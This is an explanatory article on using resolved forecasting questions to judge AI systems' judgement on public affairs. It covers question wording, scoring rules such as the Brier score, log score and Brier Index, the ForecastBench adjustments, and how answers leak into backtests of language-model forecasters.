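# Resolved forecasting questions as a test of AI judgement on public affairs

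## What is a resolved forecasting question, and why use one to test judgement?

A forecasting question asks about a future event in terms precise enough that anyone can look up the answer on a stated date. Forecasters answer with probabilities, and the question is resolved when, once that date arrives, whoever runs it rules on which answer came true. Since the 1980s researchers have used such questions to compare experts, amateurs and statistical rules on elections, wars, prices and laws. In recent years they have also put them to large language models, the text-producing AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Forecasters commit to a number before anyone knows the outcome, so the test is hard to dispute afterwards. People who work on forecasting disagree about how much a good record proves about a system's judgement.

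### One question from start to finish

On 4 March 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk, a label that bars a firm from government contracts. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported the decision for the Associated Press in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts on public events, asked, "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" The question is an example in Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which describes a tournament for bots, programs that fetch questions and submit forecasts on their own.

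The wording leaves open what counts as "designated", so the question writer has to settle that in advance in the resolution criteria. In *Anthropic vs USG*, dated 12 March, a forecaster whom Metaculus was paying to compete in its spring tournament explained the difficulty. The government had acted under two statutes, one covering defence procurement and the other reaching federal agencies more widely, and Anthropic had to bring its challenges in separate courts, one in California and one in Washington. The courts could produce a No only by blocking both actions, but somebody who read only the question's title might have thought a win in California was enough.

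On that day Metaculus users as a group gave a probability of 50%, and this forecaster gave 43%. The forecaster reached 43% by simulating the litigation 200,000 times, with an estimate for each step: 83% that the California judge would grant relief, 45% that her order would reach the second statute, and about 22% that the government would get a ruling suspended while it appealed. In an earlier draft the forecaster had given 14%, because it had believed that either court could rule on both designations.

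Forecasting on a question stops at a closing time, which need not be the date in the question, and forecasters then wait for the outcome. In the bot tournament, Metaculus kept each question open for an hour and a half and scored the last forecast in place when it closed. Some questions also went to Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus pays to forecast and selects for their strong records and clear reasoning. They had three days.

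The question resolved Yes, so a forecast of 50% did slightly better than one of 43%, and both did much better than the abandoned 14%. The resolution doesn't show why the answer was Yes. In the simulations, a Yes could happen because the judge refused relief, because a higher court suspended her order, or because she ruled for Anthropic on one statute only. Forecasters who gave the same probability would have scored the same whichever route they expected. The question also didn't cover everything a reader might care about. *Anthropic vs USG* calls the Metaculus question a legal one, not a practical one. The same forecaster gave 91% to Anthropic staying effectively shut out of federal business even if the designation fell, since a presidential directive had separately told agencies to stop using its products.

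### What the wording has to settle

Most questions have a title, some background, resolution criteria, fine print for awkward cases, and a date. Of the questions in the spring bot tournament, 56% were yes-or-no, 31% asked for a number and 13% offered a list of options. Questions about numbers from an official series are easy to resolve. For example, Metaculus asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026 and resolved the question at $4.103 a gallon, using Energy Information Administration figures.

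Some political events are nearly as easy. *Will Keir Starmer cease to be the prime minister* (2025), from Good Judgment Open, the public site of the forecasting company Good Judgment Inc., needed little fine print, because a prime minister either leaves office before 1 October 2025 or does not. The question closed on that date with the crowd's final forecast at 3%, and resolved No. Court rulings take more care. The same site's *Before 1 January 2027, will the Paris Court of Appeal rule that* (2026), on whether Marine Le Pen may run for the French presidency in 2027, had to specify which rulings count: a suspension of her ban from office, a shortening of the ban that leaves her free to run, or the overturning of her conviction.

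During the Iran war of 2026, several platforms asked when shipping through the Strait of Hormuz would return to normal, but "normal" can mean different things to different people. Kalshi, a US prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, defined it with a number in *When will traffic at the Strait of Hormuz return to normal?* (2026). The mid-June contract paid out if the seven-day average of ship transits rose above 60 before 15 June, according to the International Monetary Fund's PortWatch data, so two people with opposite views of the war could agree on whether that had happened.

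The answer to such a precise question can be correct and still mislead. Metaculus' *Will shipping traffic through the Strait of Hormuz return to normal* asked about "any day before September 2026", so one normal day was enough for a Yes. Metaculus showed 68% with 54 forecasters taking part, and the question later resolved Yes. On 6 August, the Australian bank CommBank still thought a reopening was not imminent and gave 55% odds to a deal by early September (*Strait of Hormuz could reopen a month earlier than expected*, 2026). The Yes was correct under the question's wording, but a shipowner who took it to mean that the strait was open would have been wrong for part of the summer.

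Sometimes the wording fails altogether. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring bot tournament, which left 297 to score.

### Why public affairs lack an answer key

An examiner can mark a mathematics exam against known solutions, but nobody has an answer key for whether a government handled a crisis well. The usual substitute is to ask experts, but this tests whether an answer agrees with those experts, who often disagree with each other. If a panel grades an AI system's essay on sanctions policy, the marks will depend partly on the panel's existing views about sanctions.

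Waiting for events is a limited way to test judgement, because much commentary commits its author to very little. *Anthropic vs USG* quotes the legal site Lawfare, which had written of the Anthropic case that the designation "won't survive first contact with the legal system". The designation was still in force on 1 May, but a defender could reply that a court might yet strike it down, or that the phrase did not refer to a preliminary ruling. The sentence gives no date or probability, so the dispute can continue indefinitely. Other claims can be checked in principle, but only ten years later, or only under a policy that nobody adopts.

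With a forecasting question, people avoid this problem by agreeing on the test before they know the result. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions about 2026 on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contains an example. "Will Congress do a good job?" is too vague to be useful. "Will Congress's approval rating exceed 40% on 1 December?" is better, and it improves further if it names the New York Times tracker and says which update counts. Each revision makes the answer easier to look up but moves the question further from the original concern, since a legislature can be popular and still do its job badly.

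Asking about future events also ensures that an AI system cannot have memorised the answers. Language models learn from enormous quantities of text, which may include the answers to an old test. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a continually refreshed set of forecasting questions, therefore includes only questions with no known answer at the time of the forecast.

### Experts, tournaments and superforecasters

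Researchers tested human judgement this way before they tested AI models. From the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked them to put probabilities on future events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports that the experts did little better on average than someone who spread the probability evenly over the possible answers, and worse than simple statistical rules that extrapolated from the past. Experts who drew on many partial explanations, whom Tetlock called foxes, forecast better than those he called hedgehogs, who fitted events to one large theory.

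Between 2011 and 2015 the US intelligence agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran a tournament in which university teams forecast the answers to several hundred questions on world affairs. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. After each year it named roughly the top-scoring 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters" and had them work together in small teams the next year.

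Superforecasters were chosen by their scores from the previous year, so some may only have been lucky, but they stayed ahead on new questions the following year. According to a 2026 summary in Hindustan Times, the main result of the 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues is that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from events that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This result does not establish whether events they gave a 70% chance happened 70% of the time, which is a separate property. The superforecasters also had each other's company and strong encouragement, so the gap does not measure individual talent alone. Even so, the finding changed what people expected of political forecasting, because it showed that forecasting was partly a skill that lasted from one year to the next and that resolved questions could identify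 it.

### How language models entered

Language models did poorly on early tests of the same skill. Karger and colleagues gave 200 questions to superforecasters, members of the public, and models from 2023 and 2024. The best models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the median answer of people with little or no forecasting experience, and clearly worse than the superforecasters. Some other studies from the period claimed that models matched human crowds, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, does not consider them conclusive. By 2026, contests between people and AI systems were close. Metaculus found its Pros ahead of a team of ten bots by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. Hindustan Times reported that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots, for the first time. Telling the Future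 (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, withdrew its verdict from a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

In these comparisons, "an AI forecaster" can be a single model or a scaffolded system, which has much more software around the model. A single model receives the question, and perhaps some news, and answers. Metaculus's in-house bots come close to this. They share one prompt of about 30 lines and differ mainly in the model they use, though even they search for news and combine five attempts. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring bot tournament, is a scaffolded system. Its maker says in the Metaculus report that it runs several research processes in parallel, takes screenshots of the web pages that will decide the question, and combines the results of repeated runs. When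 such a system scores well, it is hard to tell how much of the score is due to the model and how much to the rest of the system.

The human forecast used for comparison may come from one person, but it often comes from a crowd. Metaculus publishes a community prediction, which is the median of all forecasts on a question, with more weight on recent ones. A prediction market combines opinions by letting people trade on the outcome. If a contract pays a dollar when the event happens and trades at 14 cents, the price roughly corresponds to a probability of 14%. In March, the prediction market Polymarket gave about that probability to a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon before May, according to *Anthropic vs USG*.

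These categories overlap, so a contest between "humans" and "AI" in 2026 is partly a contest between mixtures of them. Telling the Future notes that leading human forecasters already use AI for research. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, bets on Kalshi when its system's forecasts indicate that the price is wrong, and bots can look up market prices.

### Three claims that a record might support

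If a system does very well in a tournament like these, the most modest conclusion is that it was accurate on these questions, under these rules. That is nearly a plain fact, but ranking forecasters also requires a sound scoring method and enough questions. The spring 2026 comparison of Pros and bots used 99 questions.

A larger claim is that the system is accurate on public questions in general. The 99 questions support this only if they resemble the ones nobody asked. There is reason to doubt that they do, because each had to resolve within a few months from a source the organisers could check. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* lists questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race, or whether the seizure of Venezuela's president will weaken international law. Some of them are about the distant future, some are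 conditional, and some are hard to resolve at all, so a tournament with a four-month horizon provides little evidence of accuracy on any of them.

The most ambitious claim is that the system is good at judging public affairs. Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) comes close to this when it presents forecasting as a test of "real reasoning", including judgement under uncertainty. The claim has some merit, since anyone who is repeatedly right about courts, coalitions and ceasefires, on questions nobody could have looked up, presumably understands something about them. But someone making a decision also needs to know why an outcome is likely, what would change it and which alternatives deserve attention, and *Telling the Future* argues that a probability alone is of limited use for that.

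The same newsletter's author, who has a stake in AI forecasting, believes that AI systems generally have worse judgement than people but forecast well anyway, because forecasting needs less judgement than he used to think. People use judgement when the full analysis would take too long. A system that can read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, or follow Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans, can do the analysis instead. If he is right, a system could build an excellent record mostly by looking things up faster and more thoroughly than anyone else. A ministry that only wants election odds need not worry about this, but it has more reason to worry if it treats those odds as grounds for asking the same system whether to recognise the winner.

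## How are forecasts scored, and what does a score mean?

The Brier score is the usual measure for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. On the Anthropic question, which resolved Yes, a forecast of 43% scores (0.43 − 1)², or 0.32, while 50% scores 0.25 and 14% scores 0.74. Analysts average the scores over all of a forecaster's questions. A perfect forecaster averages 0, and someone who says 50% every time averages 0.25 whatever happens.

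### Why square the error?

Taking the plain difference would be simpler, but it would give forecasters a reason to misreport what they think. Suppose the true chance of an event is q and a forecaster states p. With chance q the event happens and the score is (1 − p)². With chance 1 − q it does not happen and the score is p². The expected score is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

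The forecaster can't affect the last term, and the first term is zero when p equals q, so stating p instead of q worsens the expected score by (p − q)². Someone who believes 70% but announces 90% to sound decisive should expect a score of 0.25 instead of 0.21. This makes the rule a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an expected error of 0.30. Forecasters scored this way can minimize their expected error by rounding every forecast to 0% or 100%.

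Even a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if forecasters care about their average score. Sempere and Lawsen, in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, argue that cash prizes for the top few places give people a reason to distort their probabilities. An honest forecaster of ordinary ability will probably finish in the middle of the rankings and win nothing. Pushing every forecast towards 0% or 100% would worsen that person's expected score but improve their chance of winning a prize through luck. The winner of a large tournament may therefore have taken this gamble.

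Brier scores are also reported on two scales. The original version, from 1950, adds the squared error on Yes to the squared error on No. On a yes-or-no question these are equal, so the total is twice the squared error on Yes alone. This scale runs from 0 to 2, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5. According to the Berkeley statistician David Aldous, forecasting tournaments use this version. ForecastBench uses the 0-to-1 version, so a tournament score of 0.16 and a ForecastBench score of 0.08 can describe equally accurate forecasts.

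### Confident mistakes

The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse ones score lower. The Brier and log scores differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. If an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 99% has a Brier score about a fifth worse than a forecast of 90% (0.98 against 0.81), but its log score is twice as bad (−4.6 against −2.3). A forecast of 100% would have a log score of minus infinity, which no later success could offset.

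Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, so its software rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the range a question allows. In its report on the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus acknowledged that this spares bots the penalty for their worst numeric forecasts.

The log score is also proper, but it can rank two forecasters differently from the Brier score. For example, imagine a large set of countries, each with a true 5% chance of a coup this year. One forecaster says 1% for all of them and another says 12%. The first has the better expected Brier score, because 1% is closer to 5% than 12% is. The second has the better expected log score, because the log score penalizes the first so heavily in the few countries where a coup happens. Neither ranking is a mistake, but an embassy planning evacuations would probably prefer the second forecaster, since it has most to lose from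 a coup that its adviser had almost ruled out. Merkle and Steyvers, in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared a wide family of proper rules on forecasts of world events and found that their conclusions varied greatly with the rule.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can also reach the same Brier score by different routes. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts. First, group the questions by the probability that the forecaster stated. Then

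Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + outcome uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between a stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened, averaged over all questions. Discrimination is the squared gap between that frequency and the base rate for the whole set, averaged in the same way. (Some papers call it "resolution", which is unrelated to resolving a question.) Outcome uncertainty is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

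Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of the same ten events, three of which happen. Ana gives an 80% chance to five events, including the three that happen, and 10% to the other five. Ben gives 30% to all ten.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.025 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0.09 | 0 |
| Outcome uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.145 | 0.21 |

In her first group, Ana said 80% and the events happened 60% of the time, a squared gap of 0.04. In her second group, she said 10% and none of the events happened, a squared gap of 0.01. The average squared gap is 0.025. The two frequencies, 60% and 0%, are each 30 points from the base rate of 30%, so discrimination is 0.3², or 0.09. Outcome uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Her score is therefore 0.025 − 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.145, which is also the average of her ten squared errors.

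Ben is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone who wants to know which three events to prepare for. Although Ana is overconfident, her forecasts narrow the likely events to five. Her error is also easier to correct. Someone with a long record of her forecasts could learn to read her 80% as 60% and her 10% as nearly zero, which would lower her score on these ten questions to 0.12. No such correction would make Ben's forecasts informative. Cassi, a company whose forecasting system is among the leaders on ForecastBench, leaves out this kind of correction. It finds that current language models already produce broadly well-calibrated forecasts, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* in January 2026. If that is right, such systems have most to gain from better discrimination.

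The split works less well for public affairs than for weather. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that it suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain. Tournament questions cover many topics and time spans, and forecasters revise their answers while a question is open. A forecaster could be overconfident about ceasefires and underconfident about petrol prices, yet look well calibrated because the errors cancel. Calibration is also hard to judge from small groups of forecasts. If each of Ana's first five events truly had an 80% chance, three or fewer would still happen about a quarter of the time, so these ten questions can't show that she is overconfident.

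### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Even someone who knew the true chance of every event would have an expected Brier score of q(1 − q) on each question, which is the leftover term from the first equation. That is 0.24 for events with a 40% chance and about 0.02 for events with a 2% chance, so a forecaster can look twelve times better just by answering easier questions.

*Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) describes a hypothetical copy of Metaculus that asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars before 2020 instead of before 2030. Its users would get better scores with no more skill, because the 2020 question is easier. This can happen without any intent to cheat, since a person's mean Brier score depends on which events they chose to forecast, as *An IRT forecasting model* observes. A company's advertised Brier score of 0.10 therefore means little to readers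 who don't know which questions were forecast.

Researchers usually correct scores for differences in question difficulty. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is a z-score, which measures how many standard deviations a forecaster's score on a question is from the average for all forecasters. Item response theory, one of the more complex methods, is borrowed from exam design and estimates the difficulty of the questions and the skill of the forecasters together.

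Metaculus's head-to-head score compares two forecasters on the questions they share. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first forecaster's probability for what happened to the second's. If the first says 0.8, the second says 0.9 and the event happens, the first scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.9), or −11.8. If the event does not happen, the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.1, and the first scores +69.3. The more confident forecaster usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, and comes out ahead in the long run if 0.9 is closer to the truth.

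An average head-to-head score can be converted into a ratio of probabilities. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of bots averaged −20 against Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, which means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability the Pros gave it, on a geometric average.

The peer score extends this comparison to everyone who answered the question, over the whole time it was open. A "spot" peer score uses only the forecasts standing at one moment, which in the bot tournaments is closing time. Zero means average accuracy, so what a peer score means depends on who else is forecasting. The Metaculus community prediction averages 12.9 against users of the main site, which Metaculus considers very good, but the same score against a field of bots would reflect a different level of skill. The field also changes over time. One of Metaculus's in-house bots, running GPT-4o, came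 fourth in the third quarter of 2024 and 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. The model and the bot's instructions changed only slightly between the two, while newer models joined the field.

Rankings also depend on whether the organiser adds up the scores or averages them. Metaculus adds them up so that a bot can't win by being lucky on a few questions. In the same quarter, two bots whose average scores would have put them in the top five finished 22nd and 24th because they had answered too few questions.

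### ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment

Head-to-head scores can't compare forecasters who have no questions in common. This is a problem for ForecastBench, because its superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024 and the newest models have answered entirely different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, therefore estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that from the forecaster's Brier score. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that a poor forecast is then penalized less on a hard question, and a good forecast gets less credit on an easy one.

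For market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, the Institute uses the market's squared error as the difficulty. If the price implies a 30% chance and the event happens, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has a Brier score of 0.36 and an adjusted score of −0.13. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market, so this part of the leaderboard in effect tests whether a forecaster adds information beyond the market price.

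Dataset questions, which ForecastBench generates from regularly updated data series, have no market price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. This treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's general accuracy and a question's difficulty, and estimates both from all the scores together. Models that took part in several rounds make it possible to compare results on early and later questions. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.03 on the questions of 2024, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.02 on the questions of 2026. The superforecasters' estimated lead over the new model is then about 0.01, although the two never answered the same questions. This works only if the old model forecasts equally well in both years. If its knowledge is out of date by 2026, the later questions look harder than they are and the new model gets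 too much credit. The Institute therefore leaves a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff.

The Institute tested the adjustment on simulated forecasters. The researchers set each forecaster's skill themselves, so they could check which scoring method came closest to the true ranking. *The Copier Line* (Dominus 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's published data and code, gives the results from the Institute's methodology note as rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect match. The difficulty-adjusted score reached 0.91 and the peer score 0.81. A form of the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over a reference forecast, reached 0.78, and the unadjusted Brier score 0.64. This is good evidence that some adjustment is better than none when people answer different questions, but weaker evidence about any particular pair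 of forecasters, because simulated forecasters behave as the researchers programmed them to.

The adjustment for market questions slightly favours entrants who get many questions on which the market had large errors. Across more than 400,000 forecasts, Dominus found that when the market's squared error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about two thirds of a unit. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions makes little difference, moving their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

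The age of the human forecasts is a bigger worry. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) warns that the extrapolation from 2024 "grows less reliable over time" and announces a new superforecaster round for that autumn.

### The Brier Index

Few readers can say whether 0.086 is a good Brier score, or whether a gap of 0.017 is large. In March 2026 the Institute made a new scale, the Brier Index, the main measure on its leaderboard:

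Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

Perfect foresight gives an Index of 100, and a constant forecast of 50% gives 50. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, convert the superforecasters' score of 0.086 to 70.6 and the best AI systems' 0.103 to 67.9. Someone would get 70.6 by giving a probability of 70.6% to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not. It does not mean that the forecaster got 70.6% of the questions right. A forecaster who gave 51% to every event that happened and 49% to every event that did not would be on the right side of 50% every time and have an Index of 51.

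A forecaster needs very little information to beat an Index of 50, which the research organisation Epoch AI describes as an uninformed guess. If a fifth of the events in a set happen, forecasting 20% for every event gives an Index of 60.

Taking the square root also stretches the scale near the top. Improving the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.22 adds about 2 points to the Index, while improving it from 0.10 to 0.08 adds more than 3. A straight trend on one scale is therefore a curve on the other. When the Institute switched scales, that change alone moved its projected date for AI systems to catch up with superforecasters from March to May 2027. The shift was small compared with the uncertainty range of about two years around each date.

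The Index is not a proper scoring rule. The Institute first claimed it was, because the Index always ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but withdrew the claim on 5 March after readers objected. With one question, the Index reduces to the plain difference between forecast and outcome, so a forecaster does best by saying 0% or 100%. The distortion shrinks quickly as questions are added. In the Institute's example of ten independent events, each with a 70% chance, the best forecast is very close to 70%. ForecastBench uses hundreds of questions and takes the square root only after averaging, so the leaderboard order did not change.

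### Why the superforecasters' Index fell

Published Index figures from different dates are not comparable, even for the same forecasts. An adjusted score can be negative, so before taking the square root, the Institute adds a constant so that the score resembles an ordinary Brier score. For market questions, the constant is the average difficulty of the market questions in the pool, which changes as new questions resolve.

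Dominus calculated the effect on the superforecasters. On their 57 resolved market questions, they had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Their forecasts date from 2024 and the outcomes are known, so this score should not change. But the constant rose by more than a third between April and August 2026, as harder questions entered the pool.

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
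|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Constant | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

Because the author is pseudonymous, these figures need checking against other sources. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published in April by Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, also gives 80.3 for that month and converts it to a Brier score of roughly 0.039. The August figure of 75.6 is less secure because it rests on Dominus's own calculations. He calculated the constant from the Institute's published difficulty estimates and again by working backwards from the leaderboard, and got nearly the same answer. *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026), from Lightning Rod, which sells forecasting models, partly supports the fall. It puts the superforecasters' overall Index at 69.3 on 6 July, down from the Institute's 70.6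 in March, but the overall Index also includes dataset questions, so it can't confirm the size of the fall on market questions.

The changing constant also affects percentage comparisons. In April, Good Judgment calculated that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', using Brier scores of 0.059 and 0.039. Both figures include the constant. With the August constant and the same adjusted scores, the Brier scores become about 0.079 and 0.060, and the AI system's error is a third larger.

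Rankings on a single day do not have this problem, because every forecaster's score includes the same constant. By August, Cassi's newest system had an Index of 76.6 on market questions, against the superforecasters' 75.6. The drift explains the superforecasters' fall from 80.3, but not Cassi's lead. That lead comes from the adjusted scores, −0.0220 for Cassi and −0.0173 for the superforecasters, and is small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

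## Can a model be tested on questions that have already resolved?

A developer who changes a prompt today and tests it on future events may not learn for months whether the change helped, and by then a newer model may have replaced the one under test. Many researchers therefore run backtests, in which they ask a model to forecast events that have already happened and restrict its access to later information. A backtest can score more than a thousand forecasts at once, and systems built at different times can answer the same questions. The results are valid only if the model has no information about the outcomes, which has proved very hard to ensure.

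### How the answer leaks

Developers usually publish a model's training cutoff, the date when its knowledge is supposed to end, and backtests use questions that resolved later. But developers publish this date to warn users about stale answers, and they don't guarantee that the model has no later information. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked it for the date of President Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping that year, and its answer was that there was no public record of one. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They concede that this may have been a guess, since the press was already discussing a visit in October. They suggest leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question.

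Most forecasting systems also search the web. Search engines let users filter results by date, but the dates are often wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from before that month. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine selects which ones to show. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returns pages about US politics, although the date had no strong link with politics until the Capitol riot of 2021.

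Web pages also change after publication. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a report from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a query to a search service about a company's shares, with a cutoff of 21 July 2024. The answer included the share price on 23 July 2025 because the service had read a page with a live price display.

The choice of questions can also leak the answer, even to a model that cannot search. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a question from 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can only have resolved by 2025 if the answer is No. Paleka and colleagues examined two published backtests and found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one and at least 10% in the other needed no forecasting for this kind of reason. Researchers can avoid the problem by using a question only if they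 could have confirmed every possible answer by the day of the test.

Questions that researchers write from news reports after the event are harder to repair. Newspapers report school closures but rarely report that schools stayed open, so the questions lean towards things that happened. They can also be oddly specific, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. To test how much such questions reveal their own answers, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one news-based set without showing it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

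A backtest can also overstate a system's skill without any leak. If all the questions concern the United States in 2025, many of the answers depend on who won the 2024 election. A system that assumed the right winner would beat one that reasonably gave each candidate an even chance. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend repeating a backtest from several starting dates.

### Telling a model to forget

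If researchers could instruct a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date, they could use any question from the past. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 questions had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 had resolved after the latest cutoff. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the models had complied, they should have done about equally well on both groups.

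The models did much better on questions whose answers they had probably seen. Telling them to suppress that knowledge removed 48% of the gap in Brier scores. The instruction worked worst on public affairs, where it removed only 33%, compared with 91% on business questions. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of elections and wars is hard to suppress because these events get so much coverage.

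Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reveal the problem. Li and colleagues compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a question before answering. When asked to explain their forecasts, the reasoning models avoided referring to later events 98.8% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary models. But their remaining gap was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the ordinary models.

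The later questions might have been harder. Metaculus users found the two groups about equally difficult, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243 for their early forecasts, but they could read current news. A model that followed the instruction would be forecasting 2025 from the end of 2022, which is harder than forecasting 2023. Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204, although it did slightly better than DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions that were in neither model's training data. This is only one pair of models, but leaked answers are the obvious explanation for the gap.

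Backtests therefore need questions that resolved after training ended. Paleka and colleagues point out that this leaves fewer and fewer usable questions, because developers now train on data from closer to the release date and replace their models sooner.

### FiveThirtyNine

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, announced a "superhuman" forecasting bot called FiveThirtyNine (539). The bot is mainly a long prompt that tells GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons for and against, choose a probability and then check it. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested it on 177 Metaculus questions that resolved after October 2023, GPT-4o's stated cutoff, and let it read only articles dated before the forecast.

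They reported an accuracy of 87.7% for the bot and 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd, with a margin of error of 1.4 points, twice the bot's lead. The announcement gave no Brier scores. Accuracy usually means the share of questions on which the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so if an event happens, a forecast of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. Paleka and colleagues advise against using accuracy as the main measure because it is not a proper scoring rule.

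Readers also soon found a likely leak. One test question was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. In *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The top result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from 19 April 2024. The commenter later found that the bot's code checked for tags showing when a page last changed, but doubted that the tags were reliable.

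The discussion also cites a rerun by Danny Halawi, who had worked on an earlier forecasting system. He ran the bot's own code on 324 questions that opened after November 2023, and it scored 0.195 against the crowd's 0.141. He also found that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the US House at the end of October 2023, the subject of a Metaculus question in the data. One participant wanted somebody else to check the rerun before trusting it, but the gap is so wide that the rerun would have to be badly wrong for the bot to have matched the crowd. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* extends the criticism to three other papers from 2024, and discloses that bots like this would make much of the company's own work obsolete if they were as good as claimed.

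Phan and colleagues had qualified the claim in the announcement itself. They used "superhuman" to mean about as accurate as a crowd, and they admitted that the bot did poorly on recent events and on questions about to resolve. Paleka and colleagues say the system also filtered out articles containing obvious later information. They object that such a filter misses some leaks and adds a bias of its own. For example, an old article might have predicted peace and later gained a paragraph about an attack. The filter would remove the whole article, so the bot would never see the misleading prediction that human forecasters could read at the time.

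### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

A year later, Bridgewater's researchers made a more careful case. In their AIA Forecaster, ten agents, each normally running OpenAI's o3 model, research a question independently. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them, searches for evidence to settle them, and revises the average forecast if it is confident. The system then moves the result away from 50% by multiplying the log odds by √3 (about 1.73), which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%.

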